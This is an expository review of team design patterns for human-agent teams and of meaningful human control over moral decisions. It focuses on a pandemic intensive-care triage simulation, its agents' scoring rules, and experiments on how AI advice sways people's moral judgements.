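# Team design patterns for human-agent teams and perceived human control over moral decisions

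## Team design patterns and human control over moral decisions

A human-agent team is one or more people working towards a shared goal with one or more artificial agents, which are software or robots that act with some independence. Some of the team's decisions are moral, meaning that moral values or ethical guidelines bear on the choice. A team design pattern is a reusable description of who does what in such a team, along with the pattern's requirements, advantages and disadvantages. Since about 2020, a small number of researchers, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, have used these patterns to study how people can keep control over moral decisions they share with a machine.

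Suppose two patients need intensive care during a pandemic and only one bed is free. A doctor and an agent are triaging patients together. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) describe three designs for this team, each with a different way of deciding who gets the bed.

In the advice design, which the authors call "data-driven decision support", the agent has learned from earlier patients and other doctors' decisions about them. It shows the doctor the chance of survival under each kind of care, recommends a placement and explains the recommendation. The doctor makes the decision for these two patients and for everyone else. Since the agent never decides, it needs no model of moral values. The authors expected doctors to feel fully in control, but also to be swayed by the advice without noticing and to have as heavy a workload as before.

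In the divided design ("dynamic task allocation"), the agent estimates the moral sensitivity of each case, meaning how strongly it engages moral values. It passes both patients to the doctor and continues placing the others. If a third patient needs intensive care while beds are still short, the agent passes that one on as well. The doctor can change the allocation at any time. The agent has to recognise that a life is at stake, but it does not have to know how to weigh one life against another. The design's weak point is that a doctor who is too busy to check the allocation cannot use the override in practice. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), from the same group, instead describe the human as assigning some of the patients to the agent, so descriptions of the design differ on who does the sorting.

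In the autonomous design ("supervised autonomy"), the doctor answers questions about moral values before any patient arrives, and the designers turn the answers into rules. This step is called value elicitation. The agent then places every patient at machine speed while the doctor watches, asks for explanations and collects corrections for the next round of elicitation. In the group's simulation, the rules could give two patients equal scores when only one bed was available. The autonomous agent then gave the bed to the first patient, whereas the agent in the divided design left the decision to the human.

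### The pattern language

Design patterns come from architecture. The master's thesis *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (van Stijn, 2021) traces them to Christopher Alexander, who noticed in the 1970s that common design problems usually end in similar solutions. Upstairs bathrooms differ from house to house, but they all need piping, a sufficient foundation and safe electricity. A pattern records what the solutions share and leaves the rest to the individual design. Software engineers later adopted the idea.

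The earliest work on human-machine teams listed on TU Delft's wiki page *Team Design Patterns* is a 2016 set of patterns for robot-assisted disaster response. Each pattern was labelled "proto" if it was under construction or "grounded" if it had support such as an experiment. In *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns* (2018), Jurriaan van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues proposed building a library of patterns. In 2019, van Diggelen and Johnson introduced a graphical language for them. They wanted it to be simple enough for non-experts to discuss, general enough to cover many kinds of teamwork, descriptive enough to distinguish one solution from another, and structured enough to lead to a formal specification.

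In the conference talk *Human and AI*, van Diggelen (2019) specified a pattern for remotely piloting a drone formally rather than as a drawing. The human has an engagement of 1.0 in teleoperating, while the machine has 0.1 in teleoperating and 1.0 in carrying out instructions. The specification also records when to use the pattern (the machine has limited autonomy and skilled operators are available), its benefit (a single clear point of control) and its drawback (a heavy load on the operator). The talk's stated goal was a pattern library for meaningful human control.

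A drawing in this language shows people and agents as figures lifting blocks, which stand for pieces of work. Two figures under one block do that work jointly. A solid block stands for direct work, which brings the team closer to its goal. A hatched or half-transparent block stands for indirect work, such as supervising or handing over a task, which only helps the team work better. Each frame shows one allocation of work, and arrows between frames show how the allocation changes over time. A dashed arrow from a figure to one of those arrows means that the figure starts the change. For moral decisions, *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) colours moral work red and all other work blue. Hearts on the figures show moral capacity. A person has a full heart, while an agent has a full heart, a partial one or none.

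The conventions have changed somewhat. In the 2021 paper, a dashed arrow between frames means a delay of days or longer, and a dashed arrow between figures means that one observes the other.

Van Stijn gives an example of how drawing a team design pattern can reveal a missing task before anyone builds the robot. A blind man, Jason, is walking to a doctor's appointment with a robotic guide dog. At a junction where they need to turn right, someone cries for help from the left. In the simplest pattern, Jason follows and the dog guides, and a team built that way might walk on because neither has the job of noticing such events. A second pattern adds a red block, "scan for abnormalities", above Jason. A dashed arrow leads from him to a new frame, in which the dog stands still and he decides whether to change the route. In a third pattern, the dog also scans, can start the switch to the new frame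 itself, and supports Jason's decision, for instance by reminding him how urgent his appointment is.

### Four ways to divide moral work

The 2020 paper treats moral decision-making as a job for the team, because its authors thought that an agent with human-level moral judgement was out of reach in the short term, if it was possible at all. They separated the moral decision from three kinds of supporting work. Moral supervision means noticing that a situation has moral dimensions and judging whether these matter enough to call for a moral decision instead of a routine one. Value elicitation makes a person's values explicit and transfers them to the agent, once or repeatedly. Explaining the moral context gives another team member what they need to take part.

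They then distinguished four types of team member by their competence at moral supervision and decision-making. They assumed that a human agent can do both. An artificial agent can do neither, and they placed most AI systems of the time in this category. A partial artificial moral agent can support someone more competent but cannot do all of the supervising and deciding alone. A full artificial moral agent makes moral decisions independently, at a human level or above.

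In the simplest of their four patterns, the "human moral decision maker", the artificial agent needs no moral competence. For example, surveillance drones search an area by themselves, but profiling someone by appearance and movement, or warning them, is a moral decision because privacy and safety conflict. Human operators therefore monitor both the task and the drones' intentions, which takes more attention with each extra drone, and take over when a sensitive decision is coming. Operators who are overloaded, or drowsy from having too little to do, will miss some of these decisions, and the drones then make them by default. The operator is still responsible for the missed decisions, and the authors warn that applying the pattern badly turns the operator into an ethical scapegoat.

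In "supported moral decision-making", the human doesn't have to follow the task and watches only for moral sensitivity. When the human interrupts, a partial artificial moral agent explains the situation. The paper gives the example of a surgeon working with a surgical robot. A complication threatens the patient and the surgeon moves to remedy it, but the remedy could reduce the patient's quality of life in a way that conflicts with a wish the patient expressed earlier. The robot repeats the wish and explains how each option would affect quality of life. The surgeon then decides based on this information instead of acting on instinct. But the explanation may itself sway the surgeon's decision, and the authors fear this would create a responsibility gap, where nobody can properly answer for the outcome.

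In "coactive moral decision-making", the human is on standby and free to do unrelated work. The agent does the moral supervision, calls the human in, hands over the task, and explains. It also takes part in the decision, for example by ruling out some options. The handover takes time, which is a problem when the decision is about stopping bleeding. The human also depends on the agent for nearly everything before the decision and cannot intervene in the work the agent does alone.

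The last pattern, "autonomous moral decision-making", leaves everything after value elicitation to a full artificial moral agent. Each decision can then be traced back to a controlled elicitation, provided that the elicitation was adequate and the agent is faithful to it. The pattern's listed disadvantages include that nobody could effectively build it with the technology of 2020. A simulation a year later used the autonomous design, but it relied on a symptom score adjusted by rules from a questionnaire about four demographic features of patients, which is much simpler than the full artificial moral agent described in the earlier paper.

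The three designs are based on these four patterns but do not match them one to one. The divided design is closest to the coactive pattern, except that the human makes the sensitive decisions alone and can change the allocation. The autonomous design adds a human observer to the fourth pattern. The advice design has no real counterpart, since its agent comments on every decision and has no moral model.

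The 2020 paper describes team design patterns as proven solutions to common problems, but its own four patterns were illustrations that had not been tested in experiments. It left their evaluation to later work. By the labels used for the disaster-response patterns, they were still "proto". The paper also acknowledges that patterns can multiply quickly once designers nest and link them, and that a pattern assigns responsibility within a team but does not settle legal responsibility. It adds that the approach assumes moral decisions are teamwork, and so cannot help someone who rejects that idea.

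### What the notation leaves out about people

Van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, from the same circle of researchers, raised a different objection in *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*. They argued that the language has very limited means of expressing human cognition. The 2020 tables require the human to foresee sensitive decisions in time and understand their implications, but they do not break this down into what a person has to remember or attend to. The worries about overload and drowsiness suggest that a pattern can fail when the person cannot meet those demands.

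Their extension gives each pattern separate lists of human and AI requirements. The human list draws on a taxonomy of aids to five mental processes: attention, memory, perception, decision-making and knowledge. They tried the extension on a planned diabetes care system whose predictions might be less accurate for some ethnic groups. Correcting such a bias usually lowers average accuracy, so the developer faces a moral decision. In the pattern where the human does all the moral work, the developer needs enough working memory to supervise accuracy and fairness together, enough moral attention to spot a sensitive situation, and both moral and medical knowledge. The machine needs only machine learning. In the coactive version, the human needs enough trust in the machine's ability to spot such situations, and the machine has to recognise and explain them.

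Van Stijn and colleagues also described individual steps in more detail as sub-patterns. In one, the "suggesting machine", the machine simulates every available way of correcting the bias and recommends the best, and the human reviews the suggestion and picks a method. This has the advantage of requiring little effort from the human, but it also creates the risk that a person who trusts the machine too much will hardly deliberate.

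Twenty of the thirty TNO researchers and developers approached for the survey rated the patterns on five-point scales. Most found them understandable, coherent and general, though the coactive pattern was harder to understand than the suggesting machine (p = 0.011). The most common rating for effectiveness was a neutral 3, and some raters wrote that they could not judge it without knowing the implementation. So colleagues at one institute can understand the patterns, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether teams built from them make better decisions.

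### Meaningful human control

A team design pattern specifies who makes a decision, but it does not guarantee that the person in the team has control in a morally relevant sense. To address that question, the researchers turned to the debate on autonomous weapons. Participants in that debate widely agreed on a principle of meaningful human control, which holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what this meant.

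On their view, having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may press a button by reflex when a light goes on, influence only a part of the process that is not the morally important one, or not understand what the system can do. Their alternative builds on "guidance control", a concept from the philosophy of free will. The theory behind it is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of rational control over them. If responsibility does not depend on a special power to escape causation, then handing a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility. Whether humans remain responsible depends on how the system was designed, and their account gives two necessary conditions.

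- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Van der Waa and colleagues phrase this more strictly, as tracing the system's actions to a proper moral understanding on the part of one or more people.

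Both conditions can fail in the hospital bed case. Tracking fails if the doctor believes that a nurse who caught the virus on duty has the stronger claim, but the autonomous agent cannot respond to that reason because it has no information about where patients caught the virus. On the stricter reading, tracing fails if a supplier wrote the rules and a hospital manager switched the agent on, but neither understood how it would rank patients like these. This is so even though we can identify who took each step.

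Van der Waa and colleagues report a more operational definition from a NATO research group. It requires that humans be able to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. "Informed" means that they understand the situation and the system well enough to predict what it will do. "In sufficient time" can mean seconds, or months when people exercise their influence while preparing a mission or designing the system. The definition applies to all three designs. It is not met if the doctor has no time to use an override, or bases a decision on advice whose errors the doctor cannot detect.

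### Perceived, normative and moral control

These definitions are hard to test as they stand, so Van den Bosch and colleagues proposed three measurable components for the person who leads the team during operation.

Perceived control (called "subjective control" in the paper) is the person's sense of controlling the team's decisions. It falls, for instance, when the person has too little time or when an agent behaves differently from how the person thinks they instructed it. Normative control makes the team comply with guidelines from an outside authority, such as a hospital's triage rules. Moral control makes the team's decisions agree with the person's own moral values. It is needed as well because guidelines don't settle every case. If they favour younger patients over older ones and fit patients over unfit ones, they don't determine whether to favour a fit older patient or an unfit younger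 one, and the doctor has to rely on personal values.

The three do not always occur together. A doctor can feel in control of a team that breaks the guidelines, and a team can comply by coincidence, without anyone directing it. The paper accepts this second point and treats compliance as weak evidence of normative control. It also says that the three may not cover all of meaningful human control. Tracing looks like the clearest omission. Moral control comes close to the tracking condition, but none of the three directly tests whether some person understood what the system would do and can answer for it.

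Van der Waa and colleagues state that a team can be under meaningful human control with no human in the loop. The agents may produce all of the team's actions, as long as these match the guidelines and human values and the humans experience control, for example because they instructed the agents beforehand and then see them act accordingly. Some people in the weapons debate would disagree, either because they hold that a machine should never control life and death, however well it performs, or because they insist that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each individual attack.

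Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, accept control in advance, but only if the people in charge have a particular mental state. They specify such a state for each of five patterns of control, which partly answers van Stijn's objection. Control in real time, which a group of operators can share, requires situation awareness, an accurate understanding of what is happening now. Control in advance requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that the machine may encounter later. A person who sets only a goal and leaves the actions to the machine must also understand how it turns goals into actions. The fifth pattern, a team of humans and machines that coordinate when they need to, requires justified trust, and van Diggelen and colleagues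 considered it not yet feasible.

The paper's example of control in advance is a drone that photographs a village from low altitude. The operator has planned a route around the sacred buildings, so a human has already made that moral decision and the drone only carries it out. If a funeral procession then appears on the route and the instructions do not cover it, the operator may have lost meaningful control even though the drone is following its instructions.

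## The pandemic triage simulation and the two studies that used it

To compare the three designs, Van der Waa and colleagues needed a task in which one person and one agent repeatedly face moral decisions. They chose hospital triage during a pandemic and simulated it in MATRX, a software package for experiments on human-agent teamwork. They had health care professionals try the designs and interviewed them about the experience. Van den Bosch and colleagues then used the simulation for an experiment with people who had no medical training. All five researchers on the experiment had also worked on the interview study, so the experiment is not an independent check on it.

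### The task

The participant plays the doctor on duty and sends each patient to intensive care, to the ward or home. The left side of the screen shows the waiting patients, and the right side shows a floor plan with the waiting room, the intensive care unit, the ward and the exit. Each patient has a card that lists the severity of their symptoms, their fitness, and social facts such as age, profession and family situation. Fitness matters because an unfit patient may not survive intensive treatment. In the experiment, each card also had an artificially generated face and a short life story.

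Each round has 16 patients. The experiment's instructions gave only a range of 12 to 20, so participants could not count down to the last one.

Patients receive no care while they wait, so their health gets worse, and a seriously ill patient can die before anyone has made a decision. Participants therefore have to decide who gets the last bed and how long to think about it while other patients deteriorate. After placement, a patient's health rises or falls according to a fairly simple function of symptoms, fitness and care. The researchers sped up both decline and recovery, and Van den Bosch and colleagues claim no medical validity for the model.

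The experiment had three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited capacity for treatment at home. More patients had severe symptoms than the intensive care unit could take. Participants could examine patients in any order, and each placement affected which beds were left for the next patient. Someone who put the first three severely ill patients in intensive care, for example, had no bed there for a fourth. Van den Bosch and colleagues list as a limitation that the same 16 patients did not produce the same dilemmas for everyone.

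### The real guidelines behind the task

Participants worked with a simplified version of guidelines that Dutch doctors had prepared for a real shortage, known in the Netherlands as "code black". A government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, defined code black as the point at which hospitals must choose between intensive care patients on non-medical grounds. Two doctors' organisations, Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG, issued the protocol for it, *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020). Its second version dates from November 2020, the month of the interviews.

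Doctors normally consider only the interests of the patient at hand. Participants in the experiment were instructed instead to do good for as many people as possible. Under one of the non-medical rules in the official guidelines, a health care worker who caught the virus on duty has priority over an otherwise similar patient. Where the guidelines gave no answer, participants in both studies could follow their own values.

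The protocol was politically contentious when the experiment took place. In January 2021, the member of parliament Jetten asked the government to reconsider its position on the protocol, arguing that it had broad support among doctors, patients' associations and organisations for older people (*Motie van het lid Jetten c.s*, 2021). In February, the month of the experiment, van Benthem and Sie, two leaders of the medical specialists' federation, briefed parliament on the protocol (*Draaiboek 'Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname'*, 2021). Van den Bosch and colleagues assumed that the public debate would help participants take the simulated decisions seriously. The debate may also have shaped their answers, since many had probably just heard arguments about whether age or profession should count. Hospitals never had to put code black into practice.

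### Seven professionals and twenty-one laypeople

| | Interview study | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | van der Waa and colleagues, 2021 | Van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025 |
| Sessions | November 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 7 health care professionals | 21 people without medical training |
| Order of rounds | Solo, advice, divided, autonomous, for everyone | Solo, then the three designs in random order |
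| Main evidence | Thinking aloud and interviews | Questionnaires, compliance with guidelines, patient survival |

Each interview session lasted about two hours, with one professional and one interviewer. The professionals thought aloud as they triaged, and after each round with an agent they answered questions about teamwork, control and the agent's explanations. They also filled in questionnaires, which the researchers meant as prompts for the conversation, not as measurements.

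The researchers found the seven professionals through personal and professional networks. Van der Waa and colleagues call them ambulance nurses in their introduction, but according to their methods section, four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. A technical problem kept one of them from trying the divided design, but the interview results for that design include all seven, five with a high workload and two without. Counts of opinions about it may therefore be off by one.

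After the solo round, the interviewer asked the professionals to rate the simulation's realism from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 75.71 for how well its version of triage matched their own and 76.43 for how well its time pressure and shortages matched what they would expect in reality. Two of them thought the patients arrived too fast. The scores are good for a simple simulation, and van der Waa and colleagues took them as reassurance that the task was suitable. But the professionals gave them before working with any agent, so the scores do not cover the realism of the teamwork. None of them had done triage under code black either, so they were comparing the stress in the simulation with what they imagined such a crisis would be like.

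Interviews can reveal why a professional trusts an agent or ignores its explanations, including reasons the designers had not thought of, but seven are too few to establish how common those reasons are. The fixed order of the designs also makes them harder to compare. Everyone worked with the autonomous agent last, after three rounds of practice. All but the person who missed the divided design had just finished a round in which they could overrule the agent. Any dislike of the autonomous agent may have come partly from fatigue or from losing that power.

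The researchers wanted a homogeneous group, so they excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine. The participants were 19 to 47 years old, with an average age of 27, and all had a higher education. They came in groups of three and worked on laptops. They watched a seven-minute tutorial, practised with the interface and kept a printed copy of the guidelines beside them. After the solo round, they answered questions about their moral values, and the software turned their answers into rules for their personal agent. A short video introduced each design, and participants filled in the same questionnaire after every round.

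This set-up makes it possible to compare the same person's results under each design, and the random order spreads the effects of practice and fatigue over all three. Comparisons with the solo round are weaker because everyone did that round first, so a better result with an agent could come from the agent's help or from practice.

The patients are another possible source of error. The researchers made four series of 16 patients and tied each series to one condition, so every participant met the same patients in the advice design, for example. They describe the series as similar, but if one was harder than the others, the difference would look like an effect of the design. Rotating the series across the designs would have removed this problem, which randomising the order of the rounds does not.

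Van den Bosch and colleagues also warn that their participants had to learn triage while getting used to an unfamiliar agent. Medically trained people might have kept better control. With only 21 participants, finding no difference between designs is weak evidence that none exists. One study included professionals and the other randomised the order of the designs, but neither did both, so there is still no randomised comparison of the three designs among people who do triage for a living.

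### The agents in the interview study

Van der Waa and colleagues used simple rule-based agents so that the agents' behaviour would not add complexity or randomness to the sessions. They also published the code for the task and the agents.

The design describes an advice agent that has learned from doctors' decisions, but the agent's advice in the study came from the choices of ten people without medical expertise. They chose a form of care for each of the 16 patients as if beds were unlimited. The researchers ranked the options for each patient by how many people had chosen them, and the agent recommended the most popular option that was still available. The ten people also rated how much each fact about the patient had mattered to their choice, and the researchers wrote the agent's explanations from these ratings.

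Two studies used a similar pandemic triage testbed for a separate question, whether people correct an agent whose advice is biased. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) and *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a Radboud University thesis, both used only the advice design.

The agents in the divided and autonomous designs calculated a score for each patient:

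*score = symptoms + value rules*

Mild symptoms count for 1 point, average symptoms for 2 and severe symptoms for 3. The value rules come from a questionnaire on four features: age (under 60, or 60 and over), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether the patient has children. For each feature, the professional chooses which group should have priority, or answers that neither should, which creates no rule. A preference adds 0.25 for patients in the favoured group and subtracts 0.25 for everyone else. Patients with a score of 2.5 or more go to intensive care, those from 1.5 up to 2.5 go to the ward, and the rest go home.

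Suppose a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A 35-year-old nurse with two children arrives with average symptoms. All four rules favour her, so her score is 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.0 and she gets intensive care. Then a 70-year-old retired bus driver without children arrives with severe symptoms. All four rules count against him, so his score is 3 − 4 × 0.25 = 2.0 and he goes to the ward. The agent gives the sicker patient the lower level of care purely because of the professional's answers about social groups.

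The thresholds make it easier for a patient to move up a level than down. A patient with average symptoms reaches intensive care if the rules in their favour outnumber those against them by two, whereas a severely ill patient loses intensive care only if the rules against them outnumber those in their favour by at least three. Someone with mild symptoms can reach the ward but never intensive care. If the professional answers "no priority" to everything, symptoms alone determine the placement.

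This formula omits fitness, although the professionals could see it on the card and it affected whether patients recovered in the simulation. The agent would therefore treat a very fit and a very unfit patient alike if they matched on everything else.

### The changed formula in the experiment

In the experiment, the advice agent showed statistics and a recommendation. The researchers told participants that these were based on early data about other patients and could contain errors.

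For the other two agents, Van den Bosch and colleagues kept the 1 to 3 points for symptoms but replaced the four value rules with a priority score based on five characteristics:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Fitness | From −1 (very low) to +1 (very high), in steps of 0.5 |
| Age | From +1 (up to 20) to −1 (over 80), in steps of 0.5; the reverse if the participant favours older patients |
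| Profession | +1 or −1 according to the participant's preference; without one, +1 for health care workers infected on duty and 0 for others |
| Gender | +1 or −1 according to the participant's preference; without one, 0 |
| Marital status | +1 or −1 according to the participant's preference; without one, 0 |

The agent adds up the five numbers and divides the total by five, which gives a priority score between −1 and +1. It then adds this to the points for symptoms:

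*triage score = symptoms + (sum of the five characteristics ÷ 5)*

A patient with a score of 3 or more goes to intensive care, or to the ward if intensive care is full. A patient with a score of at least 2 but below 3 goes to the ward, or home if the ward is full. A patient with a score below 2 goes home.

Van den Bosch and colleagues calculate triage scores for two example patients, based on a participant who favours older people, women, married people and those in caring professions. Both patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness. The first is a single male librarian aged 28. He gets −0.5 for age, −1 for profession, −0.5 for fitness, −1 for gender and −1 for marital status, a total of −4. His priority score is −0.8 and his triage score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so he goes home. The second is a married nurse aged 62. Her total is 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3, which gives a priority score of 0.6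 and a triage score of 2.6, so she gets a ward bed.

The new thresholds changed the agent's behaviour more than the similar layout of the formulas suggests. They equal the points given for symptoms, so even a slightly negative priority score moves a patient down a level. A patient moves up only with the maximum score on all five characteristics.

If the participant has no preferences about social groups, a severely ill 65-year-old office worker with average fitness gets −0.5 for age, the guidelines' default, and 0 for the other characteristics. The triage score is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so the agent sends this patient to the ward even if all three intensive care beds are empty. The agent in the interview study would have chosen intensive care. With moderate symptoms, the same patient would score 1.9 and be sent home. If a team with this agent saves fewer patients or breaks more guidelines, part of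 the reason may be these thresholds rather than the absence of a human from the decision.

### Who sorted the patients in the divided design

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe the human as sorting the patients in their abstract and results, but the agent as doing so in their appendix. Their list of conditions has human and agent "divide patients" between them, without specifying who does the dividing. In the appendix, the agent redirects patients to the human if it has several whose triage scores differ by 0.5 or less. If a shortage forces it to give a patient less care than the score warrants, it alerts the human, who can then take over that patient.

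The appendix is the most specific of these accounts and the closest to the design in the interview study, so it probably describes what the participants used. Its rule selects close calls, which are not necessarily the most morally sensitive decisions. For example, if two patients are identical except that one is a woman and the other a man, and the participant favours women, their scores differ by 0.4 and the agent hands both to the human. If the woman is also married, the man is single and the participant favours married people, the difference grows to 0.8. The agent then decides both cases itself, even though the patients differ only in gender and marital status. The human would hear about the decision only if a shortage of beds forced the agent to lower someone's care.

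## The agent advises and the human decides

In the advice design, the agent learns before the doctor's shift starts, from records of past cases or from doctors who teach it directly. When the doctor opens a new patient's card, the agent adds its survival estimates and a recommendation. Van der Waa and colleagues also want it to show how confident it is and which facts about the patient influenced it most. The doctor then chooses, and if the choice differs from the recommendation, the agent explains why it did not recommend that option.

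Suppose the agent puts a severely ill patient's chance of survival at 80% in intensive care, 65% on the ward and 20% at home. Doctors mostly gave such patients intensive care in the past, so the agent recommends it. The doctor would rather keep the last intensive care bed for someone sicker and chooses the ward. The agent might then point out that the patient's fitness is low, in case the doctor overlooked it, but the doctor can still choose the ward. The agent raises such objections only when the doctor disagrees with it, so a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation gets none.

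The agent's survival estimates predict what will happen to the patient, but a recommendation to use the last bed also implies that this patient has a stronger claim to it than the next patient. The agent has no model of moral values with which to judge this. It passes on what earlier doctors did, along with any prejudices behind their decisions. For example, it could favour patients of a certain marital status even though the guidelines forbid this.

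The design works only if the agent has learned accurately enough how people decide in various situations and its explanations match its actual reasoning. Otherwise, the advice will often be wrong, and the doctor may adopt the errors without noticing. Even if the agent meets both requirements, the doctor must still make every decision and read the explanations as well. The design is also unsuitable when decisions are needed faster than a human can make them. Van der Waa and colleagues recommended the design for teams in which people need to experience full control and nobody can give the agent an explicit model of moral values.

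### What the professionals liked

The seven health care professionals in the interview study felt strongly responsible for their patients when they worked with the advice agent. On a five-point scale, four chose the highest rating for responsibility and three the next highest. They found the task difficult and strenuous, and were stressed by knowing that patients got worse while they were thinking. But most said they could cope with the time pressure, partly thanks to the survival estimates. They reported adequate control, and all judged their decisions to be in line with the guidelines and their own moral values, though the study did not measure either independently.

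They also liked the clear split between computing and judging. They thought the agent was doing what computers do best, finding and presenting statistical relationships, which left them free to concentrate on the decision. One said the agent supplied quick calculations while the human could make "the actual moral decision". They felt the agent supported them more than it worked with them as a teammate.

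Van der Waa and colleagues give three different counts of how many professionals preferred this design to the other two. In their findings on the advice design, three of the seven preferred it, and another two wanted to combine it with the divided design. In their comparison of the designs, they first state that all seven preferred it, then report a ranking in which five put it first. The first and last counts are compatible if the two who wanted a combination also ranked the advice design first. The claim that all seven preferred it is hard to reconcile with either count, especially as one professional favoured the autonomous design, provided that the human could overrule the agent. The safest reading is that the advice design was the most popular, probably with five first places.

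### When the advice contradicts the doctor

The professionals took the agent's advice as confirmation when it matched what they already had in mind, and many took it as a sign to change their decision when it didn't. They assumed the advice represented what doctors in general would decide, and one reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best".

The agent's advice was based on the choices of ten laypeople, and no other doctors were involved. The laypeople had chosen as if beds were unlimited, so they had never decided who should go without, the question that made the task a moral one. If two patients both needed the last intensive care bed, the agent would recommend it for whichever patient the professional considered first. A professional who deferred to the agent in that case was not getting anyone's judgement about how to handle a shortage.

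Van der Waa and colleagues saw a possible automation bias here, a tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The professionals sometimes relied more on the agent's judgement than on their own, even though they had been told to stay critical because they were responsible. Van den Bosch and colleagues discuss a related experiment by Textor and colleagues, in which people kept some trust in an agent that had violated ethical standards, even when they disagreed with its recommendation. Textor and colleagues also suspected automation bias.

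But the remark about other doctors suggests deference to colleagues, with the machine seen as merely passing on their opinion. It is not foolish for a doctor to defer to advice that seems to pool the experience of many others. The error was about whose experience it was, and neither a survival estimate nor a list of important patient features would have revealed the mistake.

We can't tell from the interviews how often the advice changed a decision. Van der Waa and colleagues give no count other than "many". The professionals also triaged a new set of patients in each round, so we can't compare their decisions about the same patient with and without advice.

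### How far machine advice moves moral choices

A doctor who can reject any recommendation has formal authority over every decision, but whether the doctor has control depends on why they accept a recommendation. Suppose the agent shows that a patient's chances on the ward are worse than the doctor thought, and the doctor changes the decision for that reason. The outcome still follows from the doctor's values, now applied to better information, so the team meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control. If the doctor changes the decision only because the agent disagreed, the outcome follows from whatever shaped the recommendation, which in the interview study was the opinion of ten laypeople about a hospital with unlimited beds.

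One way to study this is to give people the same facts but opposite advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an online experiment that did this with 1,269 people in May 2023. Participants judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some saw its reasons and others only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage who approved of pushing the stranger.

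| Stated source | Reasons given? | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Approval differed by 43 to 59 percentage points depending on the advice. Neither the reasons nor the stated source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues concluded that advice offers people an easy way to escape a dilemma. Answers to their follow-up questions fit this explanation. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT saw less moral authority in the adviser but found the advice more plausible, although the text was identical. They may have accepted the advice first and found it plausible afterwards.

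These gaps are probably larger than one should expect elsewhere. Krügel and colleagues chose the bridge dilemma because earlier research had found that advice influenced people's judgments about it surprisingly strongly. They also excluded participants who could not correctly identify the adviser and the advice afterwards, which probably removed some who had given the advice little attention. Because everyone received advice, the experiment doesn't show how much either recommendation changed what people would have thought without it.

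Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested whether people who have already made up their minds are harder to sway. The participants were 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months as part of a course. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million). They chose once without advice, again after a recommendation to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths.

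After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The rate was almost the same whether the recommendation came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%). Of these 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first.

Hardly any cadets said they were simply following the adviser, and some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. They mostly gave moral reasons, such as the lower death toll or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. The first recommendation drew attention to a relevant consideration, which may have changed some cadets' minds on its merits. But if nearly everyone who changed their mind changes it again when the adviser recommends the opposite, the outcome depends heavily on which advice comes last.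 Tossell and colleagues gave everyone the recommendations in the same order and had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

Other work also found that making a decision before receiving advice offers limited protection against its influence. In the last of four studies in Wolff's dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), people made a moral decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. They were much less likely to keep their original decision if the advice opposed it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of younger and older adults, more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after a language model argued against it. The paper compares this with earlier findings that people usually give others' advice a weight of only 20% to 30%. The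 comparison is loose because it sets the share of people who reversed a judgement against the weight one person gives to advice. The study also had no group that received counterarguments from a human.

However, people do not follow all advice. In Wolff's first study, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing lives, advice to respect a moral rule reliably influenced choices, but advice to bring about the best overall outcome had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiment, where at least 70% of those advised to sacrifice one person approved of doing so. In the third study, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two conflicted, participants chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, rather than who gave it.

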